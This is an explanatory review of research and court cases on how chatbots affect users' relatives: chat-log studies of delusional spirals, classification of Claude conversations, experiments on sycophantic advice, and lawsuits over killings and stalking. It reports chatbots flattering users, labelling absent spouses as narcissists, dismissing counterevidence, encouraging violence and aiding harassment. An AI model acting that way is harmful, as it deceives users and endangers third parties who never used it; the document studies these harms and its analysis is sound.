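Relatives usually see only fragments of what a chatbot wrote, such as a few lines a husband reads aloud or a screenshot he forgot to delete. Researchers who collect whole chat logs, or classify conversations by the million, can see much more of what chatbots tell users about other people. Most of these researchers set out to study the user, so the evidence about relatives is largely in their appendices and example summaries.

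### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in widely read press stories. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The longest log contains 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the shortest contains 125.

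The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing a behavior that might appear in a message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model then scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and a score above a set cutoff counted as a match. By this measure, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages.

To check the model, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, half of which it had flagged. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages. It caught 183 of the 191 messages that people considered a match, but it also flagged 116 that they rejected, so many of the counts are probably too high.

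None of the 28 codes records what a chatbot says about a relative. The table shows those that come closest.

| What the model looked for | Messages flagged | Users with at least five | Flagged messages in the check that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 19,940 | 17 of 19 | 7 of 11 |
| Chatbot says other people admire the user | 10,390 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 2 |
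| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 6,145 | 16 of 19 | None flagged in the check |
| User feels alone or misunderstood | 3,534 | 16 of 19 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot normalises violent feelings | 912 | 9 of 19 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot discourages violence | 690 | 12 of 19 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot encourages or assists violence | 179 | 6 of 19 | 3 of 10 |

### "Even if no one else listens"

A message counts as claiming a unique connection if the chatbot compares itself favourably with other people. One example in the codebook begins, "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking that truth". For the average user, the model flagged 7.7% of the chatbot's messages. If only 7 in 11 of those flags are correct, the real figure is about 5%, but eleven messages is a small sample for that correction. A message can count without naming anyone, so the figure doesn't show how often the chatbot criticised a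 particular person, such as the user's wife or brother.

The count for dismissed counterevidence is too unreliable to use, because the human raters did not agree on a single clear example among the 20 messages they checked. In one log, however, a user discussing AI sentience brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew, and the chatbot dismissed both. It persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". The objections did not slow the spiral, just as the mother's anger about the printer had not.

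Some chatbots also predicted how friends and family would react. One told a user to watch "the people who know you best respond with humor, support, and love". A user who expects that response and gets alarm instead may feel betrayed. The logs don't show what this user's friends and family said.

The coding rules leave out another way chatbots affect relatives. For most codes, the model had to ignore anything the chatbot drafted for the user to send to someone else. This makes sense in a study of how users and chatbots talk to each other, but it excludes the pages of chatbot-written argument that several spouses described to reporters.

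### Violent thoughts about other people

The model flagged 133 user messages as expressing a wish or plan to hurt someone. Two researchers read them all and kept 82. The category covers everything from a plan to kill to an intention to spank a child, and it does not distinguish between relatives and strangers as targets. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more of these messages.

In one published exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. It told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him, "as retribution incarnate". The employees had no way of knowing about the conversation.

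Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot encouraged or assisted violence within three messages of a violent thought in 33.3% of cases, and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage in their March 2026 preprint gives the rate of encouragement as 17%. This is probably the discouragement rate, rounded and mislabelled, because the preprint's chart and their later summary both give 33.3% for encouragement.

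The percentages include a small statistical adjustment that adds two imaginary cases at the background rate. The unadjusted counts are 28 of the 82 messages for encouragement and 14 for discouragement. The chatbot also validated the user's violent feelings after 50 of the messages. The counts add up to more than 82 because the chatbot could do more than one of these things within three messages.

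The bigger problem is that the researchers read every violent message from a user but relied on the model to label the replies. When people checked 10 messages the model had labeled as encouraging violence, they agreed with only 3 of the labels. One of the doubtful messages was about blowing up "fake worlds for fun". If the same error rate applied to the 28 replies labeled as encouraging violence, only about 8 of those labels would be correct. The true number is probably higher, since a reply that comes just after a threat is more likely to be about violence than one picked from anywhere in the logs. The label for discouragement did equally badly in the check, so the count of 14 is also uncertain.

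The logs show that chatbots have sometimes encouraged users to hurt other people, but 33.3% is a poor estimate of how often. Moore told Futurism that these conversations were "edge cases" among the users, though "obviously concerning". The founder of the Human Line Project said the findings matched the 350 cases his group had collected, but this is weak confirmation because his group supplied many of the logs. Lawyers in lawsuits over killings also quote chat logs, but they choose passages that support their claims.

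### Verdicts on people who aren't there

The 19 users had all reported harm. Sharma and colleagues instead took a random sample of ordinary conversations with Claude and found that severe distortions of reality were rare. They also looked for milder problems, and found at least one moderate or severe problem in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

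The study distinguishes three problems: Claude may distort what the user believes, take over the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions the user should make. The beliefs at risk were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, the moral judgements about a person in the user's life, and the decisions about personal relationships.

This is roughly what one would expect, because a chatbot can check a claim about physics against what it learned in training but has only the user's word for what the user's sister is like.

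After classifying the conversations, the AI models grouped similar ones and wrote a summary of each group, which protected users' privacy. The quoted phrases in these summaries illustrate the conversations but are not verbatim. More than 95% of the classifications were within one step of a human rating on a four-step scale, which is a lenient test. Sharma and colleagues warn that some summaries did not match the conversations perfectly.

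The summaries describe Claude judging people in most kinds of relationship to the user. In marital conflicts, it called a spouse's behaviour "gaslighting" or "narcissism", sometimes over more than 200 exchanges, and users reported confronting the spouse or planning to separate. It told users who were having an affair that their spouse was "emotionally dead" and the affair partner was "destined". It told users who asked about their parents or other relatives that they "don't owe them anything", and some decided to cut off contact. It called colleagues and supervisors "vultures" or "cowards", and some users resigned or refused to work with them.

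Users could also form false beliefs about people they were attracted to. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emoji and the timing of text messages as proof that someone was in love with the user. It gave probabilities for things it couldn't know, made up the other person's private thoughts, and did not recommend asking the person directly. That person might be an acquaintance who didn't know they were being analysed.

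The conversations that most resemble belief spirals are about persecution. Over roughly 30 to 50 exchanges, Claude agreed with users that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were targeting them. It called coincidences and technical glitches a "SMOKING GUN". Users built increasingly elaborate theories in which any new event counted as evidence.

### Could the verdicts be right?

Some of the people Claude called abusive may well have been abusive. Sharma and colleagues scored whether users let Claude make moral judgements for them, and could not investigate the people accused. Some users in the sample disclosed domestic violence, and telling a frightened person that the violence is wrong could help them leave. A one-sided transcript usually can't show whether an accusation is true, and this also applies to the accusations that Dupré's interviewees described.

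However, when users in one group of marital conversations defended their spouse, added missing context or admitted to mixed feelings, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising abuse. People in violent relationships do sometimes minimise the violence. But if complaints about a spouse and statements in the spouse's defence both count as evidence of abuse, nothing the user says can clear the spouse, and the verdict gives the user very little information.

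### What users did next

In some conversations, users described acting on what Claude had told them. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In one group of about 50, users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Other users in the sample moved house or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret. The study doesn't report how many relationships ended or whether the people confronted were relatives or strangers.

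Users who had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached expressed regret much more often. Sharma and colleagues found actions that seemed to go against the user's own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. The recipients included relatives, former partners and romantic interests. Some users regretted the message at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Some recipients rejected or blocked the user, one of the few signs in the study of how the recipients felt.

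These numbers probably leave out some of the most dangerous conversations. The first step of the analysis removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think a chatbot should empower such a user. That is reasonable in a study of whether AI undermines people's control over their own lives. But if a user told Claude that he wanted to frighten his former wife, the conversation could be removed, and the results would not include the risk to her.

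In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those the researchers judged to have a moderate or severe problem received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Only the user can rate a conversation, so a wife whom Claude has called a narcissist can't give it a thumbs-down. A company that trained a chatbot only on such ratings could therefore reward it for judging her.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which scores replies during training, has this bias. The model scored up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the problem behaviour. Picking the highest-scoring reply did not change the rate of the behaviour much. This suggests that the training signal neither strongly encourages these verdicts nor does much to prevent them. Experiments are needed to test whether such verdicts make people less willing to repair a relationship.

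### Users who rejected their relatives' concerns

Interviews can show how users saw their families during a spiral. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on 60- to 90-minute interviews with nine people recruited from an online community for those who had been through one. The interviews began in November 2025. The study had reached 15 participants by April 2026, but the published findings cover only the first nine.

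One theme, "insulation from reality", includes rejecting the concerns of family members and others nearby. One participant said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." Someone who feels this productive may hear a relative's worry as an attack on their work. Another participant tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, which meant relying on it to assess its own trustworthiness.

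*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), the researchers' summary, adds that some participants lost money, lost sleep or had strained relationships. Some publicised their AI-assisted work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Many had started with practical tasks, which matches what relatives told reporters. This agreement is useful because the accounts come from the users themselves, who have less reason than an estranged spouse to blame the chatbot for a failed marriage, though they may have other reasons, such as embarrassment about what they did.

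Interviews with nine people from one community can't show how often users reject their relatives' advice. All nine had also recognised the spiral by the time they were interviewed, so the study leaves out people who still believe. Someone looking back may also remember a relative's warning as clearer, or their own refusal as firmer, than it was.

### The relative's side of the conversation

None of these three studies included interviews with the relatives. If a man tells a chatbot that his wife has become cold and secretive, the log records his claim and the chatbot's reply. It can't show whether she was secretly phoning doctors about him, or had begun sleeping in the children's room because he frightened her. The log also leaves out most of what he did after closing the app, as do the companion-app histories.

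Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so a user who returned the next day to describe a confrontation would appear as a new case. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected are much better for following the same user over time. Eleven of the 19 logs have usable dates, and those cover between 346 and 1,006 days per user. With the user's permission, researchers could interview a spouse or parent and compare their memories with the dated messages to see, for example, whether the chatbot began criticising a wife before or after the marriage got worse. In some cases, the order of events could rule out the chatbot as the cause of the trouble, though it could not prove that the chatbot was the cause.

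### Tests of chatbots

Logs also take time to collect, so they come from models that many people have stopped using. Among the messages that Moore and colleagues could match to a model, 81% involved GPT-4o and 11.8% involved GPT-5. GPT-5 was also sycophantic and produced delusional content, but there was too little data to tell whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o. About 60% of the conversations in the Claude study, from December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

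A benchmark tests each model with the same set of prompts or simulated conversations, and can assess a new model before anyone is harmed. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each to see whether models encouraged, resisted or escalated disordered and conspiratorial thinking. Both tests examine chatbot behaviour, so neither directly measures harm to users or their relatives.

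Most tests use a model's API, the connection for software developers, while the public uses an app or website that may behave differently, so Kirgis and colleagues tested both. They also found that the same API service completely reversed its behaviour within two months. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of what a user's chatbot will tell him about his family a few months later.

Test length is another difficulty. The longest conversation that Moore and colleagues collected had 5,067 messages, more than 100 times as many as a 20-turn test. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses real logs to model how influence between user and chatbot builds up and fades. If influence builds up slowly, a short test could miss it.

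Benchmarks could cover third parties without much extra work. A tester could describe a quarrel with a worried sister to the model and score whether the reply diagnoses her, invents a motive for her or suggests asking her what she is worried about. The tester could then describe the same quarrel from the sister's side and see whether the model's verdict changes.

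## Experiments on flattering advice and personal conflicts

Chat logs record chatbots judging users' relatives, but researchers can't tell from the logs whether those judgements had any effect. A man who comes to see his wife as a narcissist over 200 exchanges with a chatbot might have come to that view anyway. Experiments can test for an effect because researchers randomly assign some participants to a flattering chatbot, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

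The main experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). An October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues described two of them, with 804 and 800 participants, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third with 801. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their planned analysis in advance.

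### How often models take the user's side

Before testing people, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. Both rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear stance. The typical model took a clear stance on only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the statements about potentially harmful acts. Other ways of counting produced the same pattern.

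The test closest to family life used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts where readers had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. Stanford University (2026) gives an example of a model excusing a user without saying outright that they were right. The user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

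The 51% is close to what chance would produce. The researchers told the models to output only one of two verdicts for this test, so a model choosing at random would have cleared about 50% of the posters. The result shows that someone whom Reddit would blame has roughly an even chance of hearing otherwise from a chatbot. It doesn't show that the models favoured the person typing, since they might be lenient towards everyone or bad at judging disputes.

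Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, separated these explanations by giving seven models the same 200 posts twice. They first presented each post as somebody else's story and asked for comments on the narrator's actions, then sent it as the user's own message. Models that had found the narrator at fault dropped that judgement for the user in between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. This is better evidence that models side with the user, because it compares each model with itself and doesn't depend on Reddit's judgements being right. However, some of the criticism may have disappeared only because the second version didn't ask for comments.

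Anthropic examined how people ask Claude for personal guidance, starting from about 639,000 conversations in March and April 2026. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Both subjects also recur in spouses' accounts to reporters. The 25% can't be compared directly with the 51%, because many people who ask for relationship advice have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also reports that the newer Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

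### Mood and wording

Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling lately. On average, every mood they tried made the models drop more of their criticism. Loneliness added the most, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3, while joy added 7.8. A user who has stopped speaking to his family and says he is lonely may therefore hear even less about his own part in the quarrel.

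How a user phrases a request seems to matter less than what the request implies. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 messages about romantic problems, reworded each in eight ways, and sent them to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Half of the versions defended the user's position, for example by ending, "I don't have to stop feeling this way, right?" Whether the message was a statement, a question or a command made no systematic difference.

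After each reply, the researchers asked, "Are you sure?" According to human ratings averaged across the wordings, GPT-5 Mini's second reply accepted the user's premises about 95% of the time if the user had defended a position and 67% if not. The two rates had been nearly equal in the first replies. Gemini showed almost no gap, and ratings from the automated judge that Choi and colleagues preferred for this measure showed the opposite pattern in GPT-5 Mini, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

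### Three experiments on people

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. Each person read a reply that either said they were not at fault, as GPT-4o had, or agreed with Reddit users that they were. The researchers also made the reply's tone either warm and personal or neutral and machine-like.

Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how right their behaviour had been and how much they agreed with three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves. The average of the three agreement ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

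In the second experiment, new in the Science version, 801 people were told that the reply came from either a human or an AI, although an AI had generated all of the replies.

In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real dispute about boundaries in a relationship, meddling in someone's business, leaving someone out or making someone uncomfortable. They discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4o, but the researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

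| Experiment | People | Flattered group felt more in the right by | Flattered group was less willing to repair by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own lives. Based on the published percentages, willingness to repair averaged about 4.4 in the flattered live-chat group and 4.9 in the other live-chat group. The scale's midpoint is 4, so even the flattered participants leaned slightly towards making amends on average.

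Flattery changed how right participants felt more than it changed their willingness to repair the relationship. The confidence intervals give a rough estimate of both effects. If one participant were picked at random from each live-chat group, the flattered one would be less willing to repair the relationship about 57% of the time and would feel more in the right about 67% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if flattery made no difference.

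About 75% of people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages from the imagined disputes, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. If a wife reminds her husband that he is only quoting a chatbot, he may agree and still not change his mind. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, and many participants described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest. Participants also rated its replies as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

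### Flattery or disapproval

The live chats compared the flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, and no group talked to a neutral chatbot or went without one. The half-point gap could mean that flattery made people less willing to repair the relationship, that disapproval made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they did not include a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

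Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove the validating language from each reply. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, they compared it with a flattering chatbot after a single conversation about a conflict. Participants who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

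This is the closest this research comes to a null result, but it is not a failed replication, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured blame and perspective-taking rather than willingness to apologise. The two groups may also have had similar experiences, if neutral replies do feel like approval. Still, the result makes it more likely that some of the gap in the live chats arose because the disapproving chatbot pushed people towards an apology.

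Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal problems. The flattered participants rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them.

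In a separate experiment with 592 people, one flattering conversation made participants expect to need slightly more effort to feel understood by a friend, relative or partner. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. These results suggest how people might come to tell their families less about a problem without any quarrel, although the three-week study found no drop in time spent together.

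### The missing other person

Cheng and colleagues also compared the wording of the chatbots' replies and found that the flattering ones were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Earlier research has found that people who are focused on themselves are less inclined to make amends, so replies that discuss only the user's own feelings and good intentions may make an apology less likely.

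The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. A chatbot told to call the user's behaviour unjustified can hardly avoid mentioning who it hurt, so the difference in wording may be a by-product of the verdict. Flattery also did not reduce perspective-taking compared with a neutral chatbot, which counts against the mechanism. Researchers could test this by keeping the verdict the same and varying only whether the reply describes the other person's side.

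### From a mild dispute to a broken family

Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants. Minutes after the chat, they measured what people said they should do. They did not follow up to see whether anyone apologised, and nobody contacted the other party. The participants lived in the United States, and the researchers did not recruit people with delusions.

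The use of Reddit as a benchmark has also drawn criticism. Some of the posts have little to do with relationships. In one described by The Decoder, a person had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepts that the experiments show cause and effect but questions their method and interpretation.

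In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues defend comparing chatbots with strangers who have no stake in the dispute, arguing that many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They concede that nobody knows whether close friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers do. This matters for families because people who don't ask a chatbot often ask a sister or an old friend, who has also heard only one side. Future tests could use real messages, such as the 90 prompts that Tseng and Liang (2026) collected for *Chat, Should I Leave Him?* from 25 people who use AI for relationship advice.

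Several things would have to be true for these experiments to explain the divorces that reporters describe. A flattering chatbot would have to do more harm than a neutral one, or than the friend the user would otherwise have called. People who say they are less willing to apologise would have to actually apologise less. The effect would also have to last from one conversation to the next, and hold when the other person is in the same house, upset and asking to talk.

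There is little evidence on any of these points. In the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot but did not become more certain of their views. That is mildly reassuring, but the chatbot kept no memory between sessions and the topics varied, whereas a user in a belief spiral returns to the same subject for weeks, often for hours a day.

The disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied also differ from delusions, because the user knows roughly what happened and is unsure only who was at fault. A man who thinks his mother is guarding a surveillance device has the facts wrong, and asking him how willing he is to apologise would reveal little about the danger to him or to her. The experiments are therefore more relevant to couples who took their quarrels to ChatGPT than to couples in which one partner had delusions. They make it plausible that flattering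 replies hardened one side in those quarrels, but they can't show that a particular marriage would have survived without the replies.

Researchers could test this more directly by recruiting couples or siblings who have recently argued and randomly assigning one person in each pair to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. A week later, they could ask the other person whether their partner or sibling had apologized.

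### Can a chatbot help people make up?

If disapproval explains part of the gap in the live chats, a chatbot that challenges its user can make an apology more likely. The 75% who apologised or admitted fault in their messages also suggest this, although those messages went to imaginary people. A chatbot can also challenge its user warmly, since a warm tone did not change the effect on willingness to repair.

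More repair is not always better, however. The disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user as wrong whatever the facts were. In a violent relationship, the same instructions could lead a victim to apologise to their abuser. A useful chatbot would have to ask about the other person's side and the user's safety before taking a position.

Users may not choose an honest chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. An honest chatbot may therefore strike some users as uncaring even if its tone is kind.

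Two other approaches avoid having a chatbot judge an absent person. One is for couples to use the chatbot together, as in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), where participants often described it as a neutral facilitator that could ease disagreements and bring out both points of view. These impressions don't show whether couples fought less or made up sooner. The other is to practise with an AI coach. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 968 people that tested whether personalised feedback from the coach helps people respond with more empathy. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that practice helps, but doing better in an exercise does not by itself repair a relationship.

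Both approaches also need a willing user. A husband who believes his wife is working against him is unlikely to share a chatbot with her or to practise listening to her.

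## Killings, stalking and the legal claims of non-users

In a few cases, a user's belief spiral allegedly ended with someone else dead, injured or stalked. The experiments on flattering advice measured no outcome worse than a lower willingness to apologise. Police and court records document this violence better than most harm to third parties. The chatbot's role is less well documented, because a criminal court can convict someone without deciding what influenced them, and most of the detail comes from lawyers who are suing the companies.

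### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, took his mother's anger about a printer as a sign of spying. According to police, in early August 2025 he beat and strangled his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, in the house they shared, and then killed himself.

Her estate sued OpenAI, its business partner Microsoft and Sam Altman that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the case as the first lawsuit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The estate alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was watching him and agreed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. It also allegedly told him that delivery drivers, police officers and friends were agents working against him. The estate's lawyers call Adams "an innocent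 third party who never used ChatGPT".

Soelberg posted hours of videos of his conversations on YouTube, so anyone can check part of this. In them, the chatbot agrees that people are conspiring against him and tells him he isn't mentally ill. He once asked it for a clinical evaluation, and it wrote a mock medical report that put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero", according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a summary by Hagens Berman, the lawyers for Soelberg's own estate.

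The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his suspicions, but weaker evidence that it led to the killing. The public conversations contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and her estate says OpenAI has declined to provide the rest. His mental health had also been getting worse since about 2018. The remaining conversations could help either side, since they might show that ChatGPT ignored a threat or that it repeatedly advised him to see a doctor.

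### Jane Doe and the clinical-style reports

A woman suing as Jane Doe says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes the complaint, which she filed in California on 9 April 2026. The former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. Her lawyers argue that the reports' length, volume and authoritative tone made the harassment much harder to contain than ordinary harassment.

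Doe also alleges that OpenAI had several warnings. The company flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. Human staff reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it held a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. Doe then reported him to OpenAI, which she says called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further.

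Police eventually arrested the man, and he faced four felony counts for communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The charges make Doe's fear easy to believe but don't prove her account of what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI said in April that it was reviewing her complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts.

### A husband's poisoning claim

In the newest case, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI in November 2026. He says he fell violently ill and months later found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, some marked "lethal". According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, he alleges the note began with reminders to clear all conversations and log out of ChatGPT.

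Gates says his wife had used the chatbot for work and household questions before she asked it about their marriage. The chatbot allegedly amplified her belief that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and her children with nothing. She then asked about a poisonous plant and said her husband might feed it to her. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect it, the chatbot allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

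Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, so it has not been established that anyone poisoned him. A civil jury could still find for him, because it only has to think his account is more likely true than not. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police.

### Cases in the criminal courts

Two men have admitted serious crimes after conversations with a chatbot. One of them, Jaswant Singh Chail, went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. He pleaded guilty to an offence under Britain's Treason Act and received a nine-year sentence in October 2023, to begin in a secure hospital. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic but found that his homicidal thoughts came first. His chatbot therefore seems more likely to have encouraged an existing plan than to have given him the idea.

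Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). He had targeted more than ten women, many of them at gyms. TribLive reports allegations that he published women's names, photos and addresses, called them his future wives and threatened them. At last report he was awaiting sentencing.

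Dadig's plea establishes that he stalked and threatened the women, but the evidence about ChatGPT is weaker. According to Court Watch, prosecutors took it from his podcast, where he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend" and said it had encouraged him to keep podcasting. His account of what the chatbot told him may not be reliable, given that he calls himself "God's assassin". His lawyer said he had bipolar disorder and had been in hospital three times that autumn. Prosecutors did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing, according to FindLaw.

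In other cases the user's family was in the most danger. In February 2025 a man in Readfield, Maine, killed his wife with a fire poker and then attacked his mother, who needed hospital treatment. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed his wife had become part machine. The testimony is strong evidence of heavy use and of a delusion about machines, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT agreed with the delusion. The chatbot may have been only part of the delusion's theme.

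The New York Times reported in June 2025 on Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He believed that he had met a conscious being named Juliet inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. When his father tried to reason with him, Taylor punched him in the face. His father called the police, then called again to say that his son was ill and to ask them to bring non-lethal weapons. Within an hour or so of the assault, Taylor ran at officers with a knife and they shot him dead.

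Strangers can be at risk too. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide in October 2025, and his father has sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The father alleges that Gemini convinced his son that he was freeing his sentient AI wife from federal agents, and that this led his son to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport.

News reports often group these cases with crimes in which someone used a chatbot to plan violence. Prosecutors say Phoenix Ikner, accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and busy times of day. He has pleaded not guilty. Those questions don't show that ChatGPT strengthened a false belief, so the case may not involve a belief spiral. It still matters to relatives in belief-spiral cases, because the Florida victims are also non-users and their lawsuits will help determine what a chatbot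 company owes to strangers.

### Judge Seeborg's order

Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December 2025, after his mother's estate had sued in a California state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case under the Colorado River doctrine. Under this doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge may in exceptional circumstances defer to a state case that will settle the same matter.

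Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. As Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports, he accepted that the two estates make the same types of claims and rely on many of the same facts. But he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, because the two deaths raise different questions.

One difference is causation. A jury could find that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusions in a way that caused his suicide but not his killing of his mother, or the reverse. The other difference is what OpenAI knew, because a company can be liable for failing to warn only about risks it knew or should have known about. The risk that a user will hurt himself may not be the same as the risk that he will hurt someone else.

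This reasoning makes third parties' claims harder to prove. If the risks are separate, proof that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal won't by itself prove that it knew their relatives were in danger, so Adams's lawyers will want evidence about danger to other people. They could point to OpenAI's admission, about three months before the killing, that its sycophantic GPT-4o update had fuelled users' anger. OpenAI could reply that an angry message is very different from a homicide.

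The order decides only where the son's case will proceed, not whether OpenAI is liable. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) notes that the mother's case is part of a coordinated state proceeding in San Francisco, in which one court prepares many similar lawsuits for trial. The proceeding began with twelve cases, and most of those that involve a death concern users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that the motion to coordinate described eight lawsuits, five of them over deaths, and that all five of the dead had used ChatGPT. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling on liability in either estate's case.

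### Which claims fit which non-user

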